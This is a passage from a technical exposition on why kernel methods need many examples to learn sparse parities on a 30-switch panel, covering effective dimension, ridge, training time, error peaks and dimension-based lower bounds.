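The results above are for uniform inputs on the panel or the sphere. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* extends the degree limit to many other input distributions and kernels, including Gaussian and Laplace kernels, the exponential inner-product kernel and the NTK of fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. The inputs can have any covariance matrix Σ, as long as they are linear combinations of independent entries that are Gaussian or bounded.

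The effective dimension matters for these inputs, rather than d. It is the trace of Σ (the total variance of the inputs) divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σ (the largest variance along any direction). For the panel it is 30, since the switches are independent and each has variance 1. It can be much smaller than d if a few directions have most of the variance.

Suppose the number of examples grows as the p-th power of the effective dimension. By the theorem, the fitted function, averaged over label noise, then approaches a polynomial of degree at most 2p if the inputs lie on a sphere, and at most about 4p otherwise. This holds for any ridge penalty, including zero. The error therefore cannot fall below the distance between the target and the best polynomial of that degree.

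The reason is that a new input is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs in high dimensions. Its normalised inner product t with each training input is therefore small, and high powers of t are much smaller. If we keep enough powers of t in the kernel's series, the remaining terms are negligible even after the prediction sums them over all n training inputs. The prediction is then approximately a polynomial in the new input. Changing the ridge changes the polynomial's coefficients but not its degree.

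Changing the kernel's width does not help either. If the kernel is very narrow, the fitted function goes to zero almost everywhere. If it is very wide, the theorem still holds for Laplace kernels and others whose spectrum decays slowly enough. In simulations, the Laplace kernel's error was lowest in the limit of infinite width, where the barrier still applies.

The theorem applies to the panel because the switches are independent and bounded and every setting has the same length. But its bound on the degree is loose by a factor of two. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) obtains degree p instead of 2p for a special input distribution, which matches the d^k rule. Taken literally at d = 30, the looser bound rules out learning the four-switch label only with fewer than d² = 900 examples. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing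 that the barrier exists for many kernels and distributions.

Its experiments suggest that the steps carry over too. With Gaussian inputs, a Laplace kernel and the target 2x₁³, as d shrank relative to n, the error fell to that of the best linear function, levelled off, and then fell to zero. Curves for different n coincided from about n = 2,000 and d = 50.

### When the effective dimension is small

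Ghorbani and colleagues analyze the case where a few directions dominate. The inputs have d₀ signal directions with standard deviation r and d − d₀ noise directions with standard deviation 1, and the target depends only on the signal directions. The effective dimension, which is the larger of d₀ and d/r², replaces d in the rule for the number of examples. It equals the trace ratio up to a factor of at most two.

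Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, of which 10 are signal directions. If all the inputs have the same variance, the effective dimension is 1,000, and learning a fourth-degree function takes on the order of 10^12 examples. If the signal directions have ten times the standard deviation of the others, the effective dimension is 10, and learning the function takes on the order of 10^4 examples. The kernel is the same in both cases and has no built-in information about which inputs matter. It needs fewer examples in the second case because the signal directions have the most influence on x·y there.

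They suggest that this is why kernels do well on images, where the low frequencies contain most of the variance and most of the information about the label. To test this, they added noise to the high frequencies of Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. The noise makes the variance more even across directions and raises the effective dimension. On the original images, kernel ridge regression, random features, the NTK model and a trained two-layer network all had similar accuracy. As the noise grew, the three fixed-feature methods lost accuracy quickly, while the trained network lost much less.

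Irrelevant inputs with the same variance as the relevant ones have the opposite effect to a dominant signal and raise a kernel's error. The study of rotational invariance fitted kernels to a sum of squares of a few Gaussian inputs, using 500 examples. The error fell until all the relevant inputs were included, then rose as irrelevant ones were added. The same happened on a dataset of 372 residential properties with 107 features, when a selection procedure added features in order of usefulness. On the panel, the kernel cannot use variance to distinguish the four switches that matter, because they vary exactly as much as the other 26.

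## What small eigenvalues demand of the ridge, the training time and the norm

The 30,000 examples are enough to recover half of the four-switch label if the ridge is zero, the labels have no noise and the linear system is solved exactly. Relaxing any of these conditions hurts recovery of the label far more than recovery of a single switch, because the label's eigenvalue is only 4.6 × 10^-7.

### How small the ridge has to be

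The learnabilities in the κ equation are never negative, so δ/κ is at most n, and κ is at least δ/n. Kernel ridge regression therefore recovers at most the fraction

μ_k / (μ_k + δ/n)

of an order-k parity. To recover half of it, the ridge δ must not exceed n·μ_k, which is about k!·a_k·n·d^-k. For the panel's label and 30,000 examples, this limit is 0.014.

A ridge at the limit still has a cost. Setting κ = μ₄ in the κ equation gives the number of examples that recover half of the label:

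n = 29,800 + δ/μ₄ = 29,800 + 2,170,000·δ.

A ridge of 0.0001 adds about 200 examples, one of 0.014 doubles the number, and one of 1 raises it to 2.2 million.

Despite the factor d^-k in the condition, a small constant ridge works for any input dimension d. A dot-product kernel cannot learn an order-k parity until n is comparable to C(d, k), and n·μ_k is then about order k's share of the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues. This share hardly changes with d. The theorem of Mei and colleagues for ±1 inputs likewise allows any ridge that stays bounded as d grows.

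Many papers divide the squared training errors by n before adding the penalty. Their ridge is δ/n in the notation used here, and it must be small compared with μ_k however large the training set is. Ganguli and Constantinescu define the ridge this way and used 10^-4 in their parity experiments. If their code follows the definition, then with this ridge the panel's one-layer kernel could recover at most 0.5 per cent of the label at any n. Their deeper NTK probably has a larger eigenvalue, so the effect on their results would be smaller.

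### Why a ridge of zero is not zero

Removing the ridge does not bring κ to zero, because the unlearned parities still act as a built-in ridge. On the panel, this built-in ridge is 0.0198 until the kernel starts to learn the four-way parities. With 10,000 examples, n·μ₄ is 0.0046, less than a quarter of the built-in ridge. Lowering δ from 0.0001 to zero then changes the total ridge from 0.0199 to 0.0198, which makes no practical difference, so only more examples help.

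*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) calls this effect self-induced regularisation and uses it to explain why kernel regression without a ridge can predict well even when it fits noisy labels exactly. *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* (2023) traces the effect to the many features in the tail and their nearly equal eigenvalues.

The built-in ridge depends on n. When n is comparable to the number of parities of order K, *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* (2022) proves that only the orders above K contribute to it. For the panel at about 30,000 examples, this gives a built-in ridge of 0.0072.

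κ can also be estimated without knowing any eigenvalues. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) shows that 1/κ is close to a quantity computed from the training inputs alone, the trace of (G + δI)⁻¹. If G were exactly 0.0198 times the identity and δ were zero, the trace would be n/0.0198, which gives κ = 0.0198/n as before.

### Training time

Gradient descent approaches the kernel solution in small steps. Yang and Salman describe the simplest case, a very wide network with unlimited data, mean squared error and learning rate α. Each step multiplies the remaining error along an eigenfunction by

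1 − 2αλ,

where λ is its eigenvalue. If α exceeds 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the error along that eigenfunction grows and training diverges.

On the panel the largest eigenvalue belongs to the constant, μ₀ = 0.324, so α can be at most about 3.1. At that rate, the error along the four-switch label falls by a factor of e every

μ₀ / (2μ₄) = 0.324 / (9.2 × 10^-7) ≈ 352,000 steps.

A single switch takes 10 steps and a pair about 450. In practice the numbers are somewhat larger, because at exactly this learning rate the error in the constant flips sign at every step without shrinking. As d grows, μ₀ tends to Φ(0), which is 1/π, while μ_k falls as d^-k, so the number of steps grows as d^k. A parity of four switches takes about 6 million steps on a 60-switch panel. On the 30-switch panel, training all layers in the lazy regime takes about 68,000 steps, because the NTK has a larger μ₄.

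Yang and Salman tested the predicted limit on the learning rate, 1/Φ(0), by searching for the largest rate at which real networks did not diverge. When they trained only the last layer, the prediction was accurate for ±1, spherical and Gaussian inputs, and for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they trained all layers, the prediction was usually too low, especially for deep networks. A finite network can leave the lazy regime at a high learning rate and still converge.

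Much of the 352,000 comes from the constant. Centring the features removes the constant, so the largest eigenvalue becomes μ₁ = 1/60, and the number falls to about 18,000 and grows as d^(k−1). Solving the linear system directly takes no gradient steps. The training time therefore comes from using gradient descent, and one can reduce or avoid it, whereas the kernel itself determines the number of examples needed.

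With a finite training set, the training error falls sooner than the test error. The built-in ridge adds 0.0198 to every eigenvalue of G. For 10,000 examples, 0.0198/n is 2 × 10^-6, about four times μ₄, so the training error falls by a factor of e in roughly 80,000 steps. Most of this drop is memorisation, in which the network fits the labels with a mixture of thousands of wrong parities.

Stopping early has nearly the same effect as a ridge. Simon and colleagues match a ridge δ to a training time of n/δ, where t steps at learning rate α give a training time of 2αt. They distinguish an early regime, where κ is about 1 divided by the training time and extra examples do not help, from a later one, where κ settles at its zero-ridge value and extra steps do not help. With 10,000 examples on the panel, stopping after 1,000 steps is like using a ridge of about 1.6, and the later regime begins near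 90,000 steps.

They used this to explain the deep bootstrap, the observation that networks trained on datasets of different sizes have the same test error until the network trained on the smaller one has learned all it can from it. Kernel ridge regression on MNIST, with n/δ in place of training time, reproduced the pattern they found for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

### Errors worse than predicting zero

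Suppose the learner has seen a single setting X of the panel, with label Y. Since Φ(1) = 1, kernel regression without a ridge predicts Y·Φ(t) at every other setting, where t is its agreement with X. This prediction has an average square of E[Φ(t)²], which equals the sum of all the squared eigenvalues, 0.113. Its overlap with the four-switch label is only μ₄. The expected test error is therefore

1 + 0.113 − 2μ₄ ≈ 1.11,

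which is worse than predicting zero. The kernel has in effect guessed that the label is nearly constant, which is a good guess for functions typical of its prior and a useless one for a parity.

Simon and colleagues give the general condition. For an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ_i, the first examples raise the error if

λ_i < Σ_j λ_j² / (2(Σ_j λ_j + δ)).

On the panel with no ridge, the right side is 0.057. Even the eigenvalue for a single switch, 0.017, is below that, so training on one example raises the error on a single-switch label to 1.08. Only the error on a constant label falls with the first example.

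According to the test-error formula in the previous section, the error on the four-switch label stays above 1 until about 4,000 examples. Errors slightly above 1 in experiments are therefore not a sign of a faulty implementation. For example, Ganguli and Constantinescu report an error of 1.07 for an NTK with 5,000 examples of a four-way parity on 30 inputs.

### Peaks in the error

The error on the panel's label peaks at about 2.1 near 500 examples (middle column).

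| Examples | Test error, δ = 0 | Test error, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 2.10 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| 30,000 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.92 |

There are 466 parities of order two or less on the panel. About 500 examples are just enough to determine their coefficients, with none left over to average out errors. The correct coefficients are all zero, but the training labels are effectively random with respect to any function of two switches, so the kernel fits noise. With more examples, each coefficient is an average over more labels, and the error falls.

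Xiao and colleagues derived formulas that allow such a peak near n = d^j/j! for every whole number j, and they also worked out its height. The part of the target above degree j acts as noise. The height grows as the square root of the ratio between the kernel's total at degree j and the sum of the ridge and the kernel's total above degree j. For the panel without a ridge, this ratio is 7.9 at order 2 and only 1.75 at order 4, so no peak is visible near 27,000 examples. In Xiao and colleagues' simulations with a convolutional kernel, the peaks were prominent when each degree had 32 or 128 times the weight of the next, and vanished when the factor was 8 or 2. Their targets had weight at every degree, so the gain from learning one degree could hide the noise caused by the others. The panel's label has nothing to learn below order 4, so no such gain hides its peak at order 2. Gavrilopoulos and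 colleagues extended the theory of these peaks beyond the sphere, for polynomial kernels and a broad class of input distributions.

A ridge lowers the peak by adding to the denominator of the ratio. With δ = 1, the ratio at order 2 falls from 7.9 to 0.15, and the error at 500 examples falls from 2.10 to 1.07. But with 100,000 examples, the same ridge keeps the error at 0.92, while the kernel without a ridge has almost learned the label. No choice of ridge brings the error at 500 examples noticeably below 1, because the kernel can learn almost nothing about the label from so few examples.

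### Label noise and the best ridge

Label noise enters Simon and colleagues' formula in the same place as the unlearned part of the target. Noise of variance σ² in the training labels raises the panel's test error by 1.1σ² at 500 examples, 0.33σ² at 30,000 and 0.28σ² at 100,000. With σ² = 0.25, the error at 100,000 examples triples, from 0.035 to about 0.11.

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) finds that the best ridge for a given noise level does not depend on the number of examples, and that with this ridge the error falls without peaks as examples are added. It also shows that the part of a target that the kernel cannot represent acts like noise. In one simulation without label noise, the target depended on all 960 input directions but the kernel did not depend on 160 of them, and this mismatch produced a peak in the error.

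In the Bayesian reading of kernel regression, the ridge is the noise variance and the kernel gives the prior variance of each coefficient. Suppose the target's variance of 1 is spread evenly over the four-way parities. The prior gives these parities a total variance of 0.0126, so the best total ridge is 0.0126σ², where σ² is the noise variance. By symmetry among the switches, a single four-way parity has the same average error, so the rule also covers the panel's label. At around 30,000 examples, the orders above four already act as a ridge of 0.0072, which is the best total when the noise variance is about 0.57. If the noise variance is lower, any added ridge increases the error.

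With 500 examples, the label acts as noise for the kernel, and the best ridge is very large. The best ridge stays constant only while the kernel is learning interactions of one order, so one has to choose it again as n grows, for example on held-out data.

### The norm as a cost

The four-switch label's squared kernel norm of 2.17 million measures how unlikely the label is under the Gaussian-process prior. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, turn this into a cost, which is half the function's squared kernel norm. After training on labels with noise variance 1, the cost is

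½ · Σ_i (h(X_i) − Y_i)² + ½ · ‖h‖².

The zero function has zero norm but misses every label by 1, so its regularized loss is n/2. The true label fits every example, but its norm gives it a regularized loss of 1.09 million. The true label has the lower loss when n exceeds 2.17 million, which is about the number of examples that kernel ridge regression with δ = 1 needs to recover half of the label.

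If the noise variance is δ instead of 1, the threshold is δ/μ₄, the ridge condition again. As δ goes to zero the threshold vanishes, so the norm alone does not explain why a kernel without a ridge needs 30,000 examples. The κ equation shows where the norm comes in. For half recovery,

n ≈ 465 + 13,700 + (0.0072 + δ)·‖f‖².

The first two terms count the lower-order parities and half of the four-way parities. The norm matters only through its product with the ridge and the kernel's tail.

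### Does a large norm imply many examples?

A parity's huge norm does not by itself imply that learning it takes a huge number of examples. Dividing a kernel by 1,000 multiplies every squared norm by 1,000, but with no ridge the predictions are unchanged. The function 190·x₁ also has about the same squared norm as the four-switch label, since 190² · 60 is 2.17 million. Yet without noise, the kernel needs about 1,000 examples to reach a mean squared error of 0.25 on 190·x₁ and about 36,000 to reach it on the label.

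Ganguli and Constantinescu rely on this argument in a proposition about sparse parities. It states that kernel ridge regression with the NTK needs at least on the order of d^k/ε² examples to reach a mean squared error of ε². The proof has three steps:

1. The squared norm of an order-k parity is of order d^k.
2. For any method, the worst error over all functions with norm at most R is at least a constant times R²/n.
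3. Setting R to the norm of the parity gives the bound for the parity.

The third step of the proof fails. A lower bound on the worst error over a ball of functions implies only that some function in the ball is hard to learn, and that function need not be the parity. The proof drops the maximum over the ball but keeps the minimum over all methods. For one fixed target this minimum is zero, because a method that ignores the data and always outputs the target makes no error.

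Their justification for the second step is also doubtful. They compare the zero function with a function of norm R that cannot be distinguished from it using the data. But with noise variance σ², two functions are hard to distinguish only if their mean squared difference is at most about σ²/n. The comparison therefore gives a bound of order σ²/n, however large R is.

Their main theorem, about targets on a circle, uses the same two steps. In that theorem, a target of frequency q requires on the order of q² examples or more. Without noise, the κ equation gives only about πq examples for half recovery, because only 2q + 1 eigenfunctions have frequency q or lower. The approximation behind that equation is less reliable in one dimension, but the gap between q and q² is large.

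For parities and dot-product kernels, symmetry repairs the argument. Instead of a ball of functions, take only the C(d, k) parities of order k. As the previous section showed, they all have the same average learnability, at most n/C(d, k), so here a bound on the whole set is also a bound on each member. To reach a mean squared error of ε², the kernel therefore needs at least

(1 − ε) · C(d, k)

examples. For fixed k this grows as d^k, as the proposition claims, but without the factor 1/ε². Without label noise that factor could not be right for every ε, because a kernel with no zero eigenvalues and no ridge makes no error once the training set contains every setting of the inputs.

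The repaired argument works only if the kernel treats all inputs alike. If a kernel gives more weight to switches 3, 8, 17 and 26 than to the others, the conservation law still limits the average over all four-way parities, but the parity of those four switches can be much easier to learn than the average one.

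## Why no fixed kernel learns every parity cheaply

A kernel can favour some parities only by doing worse on others. With 10,000 examples, the test error of any kernel method, averaged over the 27,405 four-way parities on the 30-switch panel, is at least 0.635. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives the proof in about half a page by counting dimensions, without eigenvalues or the κ equation.

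### The dimension argument

A kernel method's prediction is always a sum c₁K(X₁, x) + … + c_nK(X_n, x), so it lies in the space W spanned by the functions K(X_i, ·), which has dimension at most n. The labels affect only the coefficients c_i, not W.

Take an orthonormal basis u₁, …, u_r of W, with r at most n. The function in W closest to a parity χ_S has squared error

1 − Σ_j E[u_j(x) χ_S(x)]².

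Now add up the squared overlaps over all sets S of size k. By Parseval's theorem, the overlaps of one u_j with all the parities have squares that sum to E[u_j²] = 1, so the whole basis contributes at most r, which is at most n. Dividing by the number of parities gives

average error ≥ 1 − n / C(d, k).

This is the limit for N random features, with n in place of N. A method that guarantees an expected error of at most ε on every parity of order k therefore needs at least (1 − ε)·C(d, k) examples. On the panel, an error of 0.25 on every four-way parity requires at least 20,554 examples. The κ equation predicts that the one-layer ReLU kernel reaches that error with about 36,000, so the best possible kernel would reduce that number by less than half.

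For dot-product kernels, the bound applies to the panel's own label, because all four-way parities have the same error on average over training sets. It also improves on the lower bound of 0.40 that the conservation law gave for 10,000 examples, which included only the error from the missing part of the label's coefficient and not the error from the wrong functions that come with the recovered part.

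If the class contains all 2^d parities, the inequality becomes an equality, so every n-dimensional space leaves an average error of exactly 1 − n/2^d. The same holds for the kernel that equals 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise, which memorises the training labels and predicts zero elsewhere. So no kernel has a lower average error over all the parities than memorisation, and an error of 0.25 on each of them requires about 805 million of the panel's 1.07 billion settings.

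Hsu traces the argument to a 1993 lemma by Andrew Barron on how well the best n-dimensional space can approximate the worst function in a class. Hsu's version allows the space W to be random, which covers random features and networks with random initial weights. It also allows targets that are not exactly orthogonal, but the bound then shrinks by a factor that depends on their overlaps. For example, if each switch were up 50.5 per cent of the time, the bound for four-way parities would be about 14 per cent lower.

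Once W is fixed, the bound holds for any use of the labels, so it covers every ridge penalty, every loss function used for fitting, support vector machines, and early-stopped gradient descent from zero. Choosing among several kernels on held-out data helps only a little. With ten candidate kernels, the predictions lie in a space of at most 10n dimensions, so the average error with 1,000 examples is still at least 0.635.

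A method that is linear in its features can beat the bound if its solution lies outside the span of the training features. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, point to a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. With one feature for each of the 27,405 parities, a learner using this penalty can find the right feature from few examples. But it has to compute every feature explicitly, because the kernel shortcut works only for the squared penalty.

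### A kernel made only of four-way parities

To check whether the ReLU kernel's error comes from its preference for simple functions, we can remove that preference by using a kernel that puts its entire eigenvalue total on order 4. This kernel is the average of χ_S(x)χ_S(y) over all sets S of four switches, and its eigenvalue for the label is about 79 times the ReLU kernel's.

Because all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, the kernel norm of a function is just a multiple of its root-mean-square size. Kernel regression without a ridge then returns the function in W closest to the target, which is the best that the dimension argument allows. If the n functions K(X_i, x) are linearly independent, the average error on the label is exactly

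1 − n/27,405.

With 10,000 examples the error is 0.635, compared with the predicted 0.76 for the ReLU kernel. An eigenvalue 79 times larger lowers the error by only 0.12 because the eigenvalues of 27,404 wrong parities are larger by the same factor.

This kernel recovers any four-way parity exactly once the training set contains 27,405 linearly independent examples. The ReLU kernel still has an error of about 0.33 at 30,000 examples.

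### A kernel that already contains the answer

The dimension bound limits the average over parities, so a single parity can be as easy as one likes. Let S be the set of switches 3, 8, 17 and 26, and take K(x, y) = χ_S(x)χ_S(y). After one example X with label Y = χ_S(X), kernel regression predicts

Y · χ_S(X) · χ_S(x) = χ_S(x),

which is correct at every setting. If the true label is any other parity, the same procedure predicts plus or minus χ_S(x), and the error is 2, twice that of always predicting zero.

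A lower bound for all kernels must concern a family of targets, because a kernel can have a single target hard-coded as its only feature. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and adds that a trained network supplies such a kernel, since the tangent kernel at its final weights can match the network's predictions. But the network needed the labels to reach those weights, so this kernel is not fixed in advance.

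Ghorbani and colleagues restrict the kernels instead of varying the target, so their results apply to one specific target but only to rotation-invariant kernels.

Partial knowledge helps in proportion to the number of parities it rules out. If the learner knows that the four relevant switches are among a given ten, only 210 parities remain, and a kernel built from them needs at most 210 linearly independent examples.

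### Choosing the inputs in advance

So far the training inputs have been random. Hsu points out that the argument still works if the learner chooses them, as long as it chooses all of them before seeing any labels. The space W then depends on the chosen inputs but not on the target.

This choice makes the problem easy for other learners. They can request the labels of the 30 settings that have exactly one switch down. Each label is −1 if the lowered switch is one of the relevant four and +1 otherwise, so the 30 labels identify all four. A kernel method given the same labeled settings has an average error above 0.998 over the four-way parities, because predictors of the form Σ c_i K(X_i, x) cannot fit every parity from these labels.

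According to Hsu, algorithms that choose their inputs can learn any parity of d input bits even when some labels are wrong, with a number of examples and a running time polynomial in d. For parities of k of those bits, the number of examples grows only polynomially in k and log d. With random inputs and noisy labels, nobody knows an efficient algorithm for general parities, and the usual conjecture is that none exists. Choosing the inputs therefore helps other algorithms a great deal but leaves the kernel bound unchanged.

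The proof does stop working if the learner chooses later inputs after seeing earlier labels, because W then depends on the target.

### Getting only the sign right

The bound is for squared error, and a large squared error does not rule out good classification. Predicting a label of +1 or −1 requires only the correct sign. For example, 0.01·χ_S has a squared error of 0.98 on the parity χ_S but classifies every setting correctly.

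The ReLU kernel can have a large squared error and still usually predict the right sign. With 10,000 examples, its prediction is 0.20 times the label plus a mixture of wrong parities with variance 0.12, which gives a squared error of 0.76. If this mixture behaves like Gaussian noise at a new setting, the sign is right about 72 per cent of the time. With 30,000 examples, this rises to about 96 per cent.

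The required number of examples still grows with the number of parities. By the same estimate, the kernel made only of four-way parities needs about 1,650 examples to classify 60 per cent of settings correctly on the panel, and about 29,400 with 60 switches. This calculation covers only one kernel, and a different one might need fewer examples.

Work on embeddings in half-spaces, which Kamath and colleagues trace to Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002), studied what it takes to represent a class of classifiers exactly. The dimension complexity of a class is the smallest number of features in a single set that can represent every function in the class, meaning that some weighted sum of the features has the right sign at every input. The margin complexity is the smallest bound on the length of the weight vector that lets every function be represented with a margin of at least 1, when feature vectors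 have length at most 1.

A large dimension complexity does not show that learning is hard, since a learner may make a few mistakes. Kamath and colleagues give a class of 2^d functions on d bits for which exact representation takes at least 2^(c·d^(1/4)) features, for some constant c, but on the order of d⁴/ε random features are enough to represent each function with an error rate of ε. They therefore define a probabilistic dimension complexity, which is the smallest number of features that achieves an average error of ε for each target, when the features may be random but must not depend on the target. This number is a lower bound on the examples that any kernel method needs, because a kernel method trained on n examples uses only n features. For squared error and parities, it gives the same bound as the dimension argument.

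Nobody had such a bound for the error rate on parities. Kamath and colleagues show why it would be hard to get. Proving that the number of features needed to classify some explicit class grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits would also prove a similar lower bound on the size of two-layer circuits of threshold gates. That was a long-standing open problem when they wrote, and the best known bound for an explicit function of d bits was about d^1.5.

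For classification, the proof covers only parities of order 1, where the label copies one of d switches. To reach any fixed error rate below one half on every such label, a kernel method needs a number of examples proportional to d, whereas a direct search needs on the order of log d. The gap is exponential, but the number of examples the kernel method needs is still modest.

### Bounding the norm instead of the dimension

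More is known if the predictor has a limited kernel norm. Suppose K(x, x) is at most 1 and the predictor f has norm at most B. The hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), so its average on a parity is at least

1 − E[χ_S(x) f(x)].

The overlap E[χ_S f] is the inner product of the weight vector with the vector E[χ_S(x)φ(x)], where φ(x) is the feature list. Parseval's theorem, applied to each feature, shows that the squared lengths of these vectors, summed over all S, come to at most E[K(x, x)], which is at most 1. So the average hinge loss over the parities of order k is at least

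1 − B/√C(d, k).

On the panel, the square root is about 166. For any kernel, with any number of features, reaching a hinge loss of one half on every four-way parity requires a squared norm of at least 6,851. The kernel made only of four-way parities attains this bound exactly with f = ½χ_S.

The main ingredient, the average squared overlap between one bounded function and a family of orthogonal targets, appears in Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*. They call it the variance of the family and note that it is at most 1 divided by the number of targets. From it they derive limits for linear methods under many convex losses, and limits on gradient descent as well. Daniely and Malach prove a hinge-loss bound with an explicit number of features. With N features between −1 and 1 and weights of length at most B, some parity of order k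 has a loss of at least 1 − √(2N)·B/2^k on uniform inputs, provided k is at most d/16. (The panel, with k = 4 and d = 30, does not meet this condition.)

Kamath and colleagues left open whether having few features forces a large hinge loss even with no limit on the weights. Malach and colleagues mention unpublished work that removes one of the two restrictions. They identify it as the limit on the norm in their main text but as the limit on the dimension in their appendix.

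For squared error, Malach and colleagues bound both the number of features and the norm for any orthogonal family, even when the kernel only has to do slightly better than predicting zero. To lower the error by a share e on every parity, a kernel needs at least e·C(d, k) features, and its squared norm must be at least a constant times e³·C(d, k). They prove the norm bound by projecting a kernel of any dimension onto a moderate number of random features, which approximately preserves the predictions, and then applying the dimension bound. The overlap argument above improves the e³ to e². Since (1 − yf)² is at least 1 − 2yf, the squared norm must be at least e²·C(d, k)/4.

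For k = 10 and 100 inputs, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 parities. By the dimension argument, a fixed kernel needs at least 1.7 × 10^11 examples to do one per cent better than always predicting zero on each of them.

Only the bound on dimension directly limits the number of examples. A large norm does not by itself make a function hard to learn, as the example of 190·x₁ showed.

### Targets other than parities

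Any large family of nearly orthogonal functions gives the same kind of bound. Kamath and colleagues apply it to a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs and weights that may grow polynomially with d. They show that approximating all such neurons to a small constant squared error takes a number of features exponential in d. Unlike an earlier result by Yehudai and Shamir, theirs doesn't limit the size of the output weights. But Malach and colleagues point out that the neurons in the proof have outputs as large as d⁴, so rescaling the outputs to an ordinary size reduces the error bound to order 1/d⁸.

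Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, prove a lower bound for learning polynomials that deep networks can express. Their target networks have L layers with the activation z², so the polynomials have degree 2^L, where L grows very slowly with d. To bring the error below d^-0.01, any kernel method, with any regulariser, needs a number of examples or a running time of d raised to a power proportional to 2^L. High degree is therefore an obstacle for kernels on compositions of quadratic functions with continuous inputs, as well as on parities. The paper also shows that a deep network can learn these compositions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples.

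The result is less informative about how badly the kernel does. In these targets each layer contributes much less than the one before, so most of the weight is at low degree, where a kernel can learn it. The lower bound on the kernel's error, d^-0.01, falls very slowly (it is 0.87 for a million inputs) but tends to zero. Malach and colleagues found that in nearly all earlier comparisons of kernels with trained networks, the lower bound on the kernel's error shrinks along with the network's error, only more slowly. Parities on uniform inputs are harder for a kernel because they have no low-degree part to learn.

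### The parity of all the switches

The count does not imply that the parity of all 30 switches is hard to learn, and a kernel whose only feature is that parity learns it from one example. This kernel is even a dot-product kernel, because the product of all the x_i·y_i depends only on how many switches differ.

Kernels of fully connected networks can't do this. The bound that Simon and colleagues derive from the ordering of the eigenvalues limits the full parity's learnability to n/2^(d−1), so its test error is at least

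(1 − n/2^(d−1))².

Reaching error ε therefore requires at least 2^(d−1)·(1 − √ε) examples. They state this for rotation-invariant kernels in general, but the ordering requires a power series with no negative coefficients, which network kernels have and the single-feature kernel above does not.

Their derivation relies on the approximate formula λ/(λ + κ), but an exact argument gives the same result. Take d to be even, and let v be the list of the full parity's values at the training inputs. Its learnability is exactly μ_d · v·(G + δI)⁻¹v. Since every even-order parity has an eigenvalue of at least μ_d, the kernel matrix G is at least μ_d times the matrix with entries

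Σ_{|S| even} χ_S(X_i) χ_S(X_j),

in the sense that the difference has no negative eigenvalues. This sum is 2^(d−1) if X_i and X_j are equal or exact opposites, and 0 otherwise. If the training set has no repeats or opposites, G is therefore at least μ_d·2^(d−1) times the identity. Since v·v = n, the learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). Repeated or opposite inputs add nothing to the bound, and neither does a ridge. The eigenvalue μ_d cancels, so it does not matter how small it is, only that no other even order has a smaller one.

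The earlier figure of 268 million examples for the 30-switch parity therefore does not depend on the approximation.

An older theorem, from Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux's *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, covers classification with the Gaussian kernel. It applies to a constant plus a weighted sum of Gaussians of equal width, each centred on a setting of the switches. If the sign of this sum matches the full parity at every setting, at least 2^(d−1) of the Gaussians have nonzero weight. On the panel, that means about 537 million training examples.

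The proof uses induction on the number of bits, first without a constant term. It pairs each input, with weight a, with the input that differs only in the last bit, with weight a′. Flipping one bit multiplies the kernel by a factor γ < 1. The pair therefore acts like a single Gaussian over the remaining bits, with weight a + γa′ on the half of the inputs that contains the first member and a′ + γa on the other half. The label has opposite signs on the two halves, so by induction these combined weights do too. Since γ < 1, a and a′ must then have opposite signs. Every input thus has a nonzero weight with the sign of its label. Adding a constant is equivalent to shifting all the weights by the same amount, so it can cancel only the weights of one label, and at least half the weights remain nonzero.

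This bound is exact, since a classifier with positive weights on the settings labeled +1 and a negative constant solves the problem. The bound holds for any choice of training inputs, even one made after seeing the labels, but only for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also observe that a support vector machine trained on this parity can predict the opposite of the right label on new settings, because a setting's nearest neighbours differ from it in one switch and therefore have the opposite label.

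If the Gaussians' centres may lie anywhere, not only on settings of the switches, d + 1 Gaussians are enough. Their centres can lie along the line on which all coordinates are equal. Each Gaussian then depends only on how many switches are down, which takes 31 values on the panel, and 31 such Gaussians can produce any function of that number. Kernel regression never finds this solution, because it places its Gaussians only at the training inputs.

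## Kernels that weight some coordinates more than others

A kernel whose only feature is the correct parity learns the panel's label from one example, while the one-layer ReLU kernel needs about 30,000 to recover half of it. Many practical kernels lie between these extremes. They don't single out the correct parity, but they give some switches more influence on the similarity than others, which helps a great deal if those switches are relevant.

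### A parity's eigenvalue with unequal weights

Give switch i a share w_i of the total weight, with shares that add up to 1, and define

K(x, y) = Φ(w₁x₁y₁ + … + w_d x_d y_d).

If every weight w_i is 1/d, the kernel is the dot-product kernel. For unequal weights, multiplying coordinate i by √(d·w_i) before feeding it to an ordinary network gives the kernel with weights w_i. The rescaled inputs still all have the same length.

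The kernel depends on x and y only through the products x_i y_i, so the parities are still its eigenfunctions. In the count of products that gave k!·a_k·d^-k for equal weights, each switch in S now contributes its own share instead of 1/d. The leading term of the eigenvalue becomes

μ_S ≈ k! · a_k · (product of w_i over the switches i in S).

Parities of the same order can therefore have very different eigenvalues.

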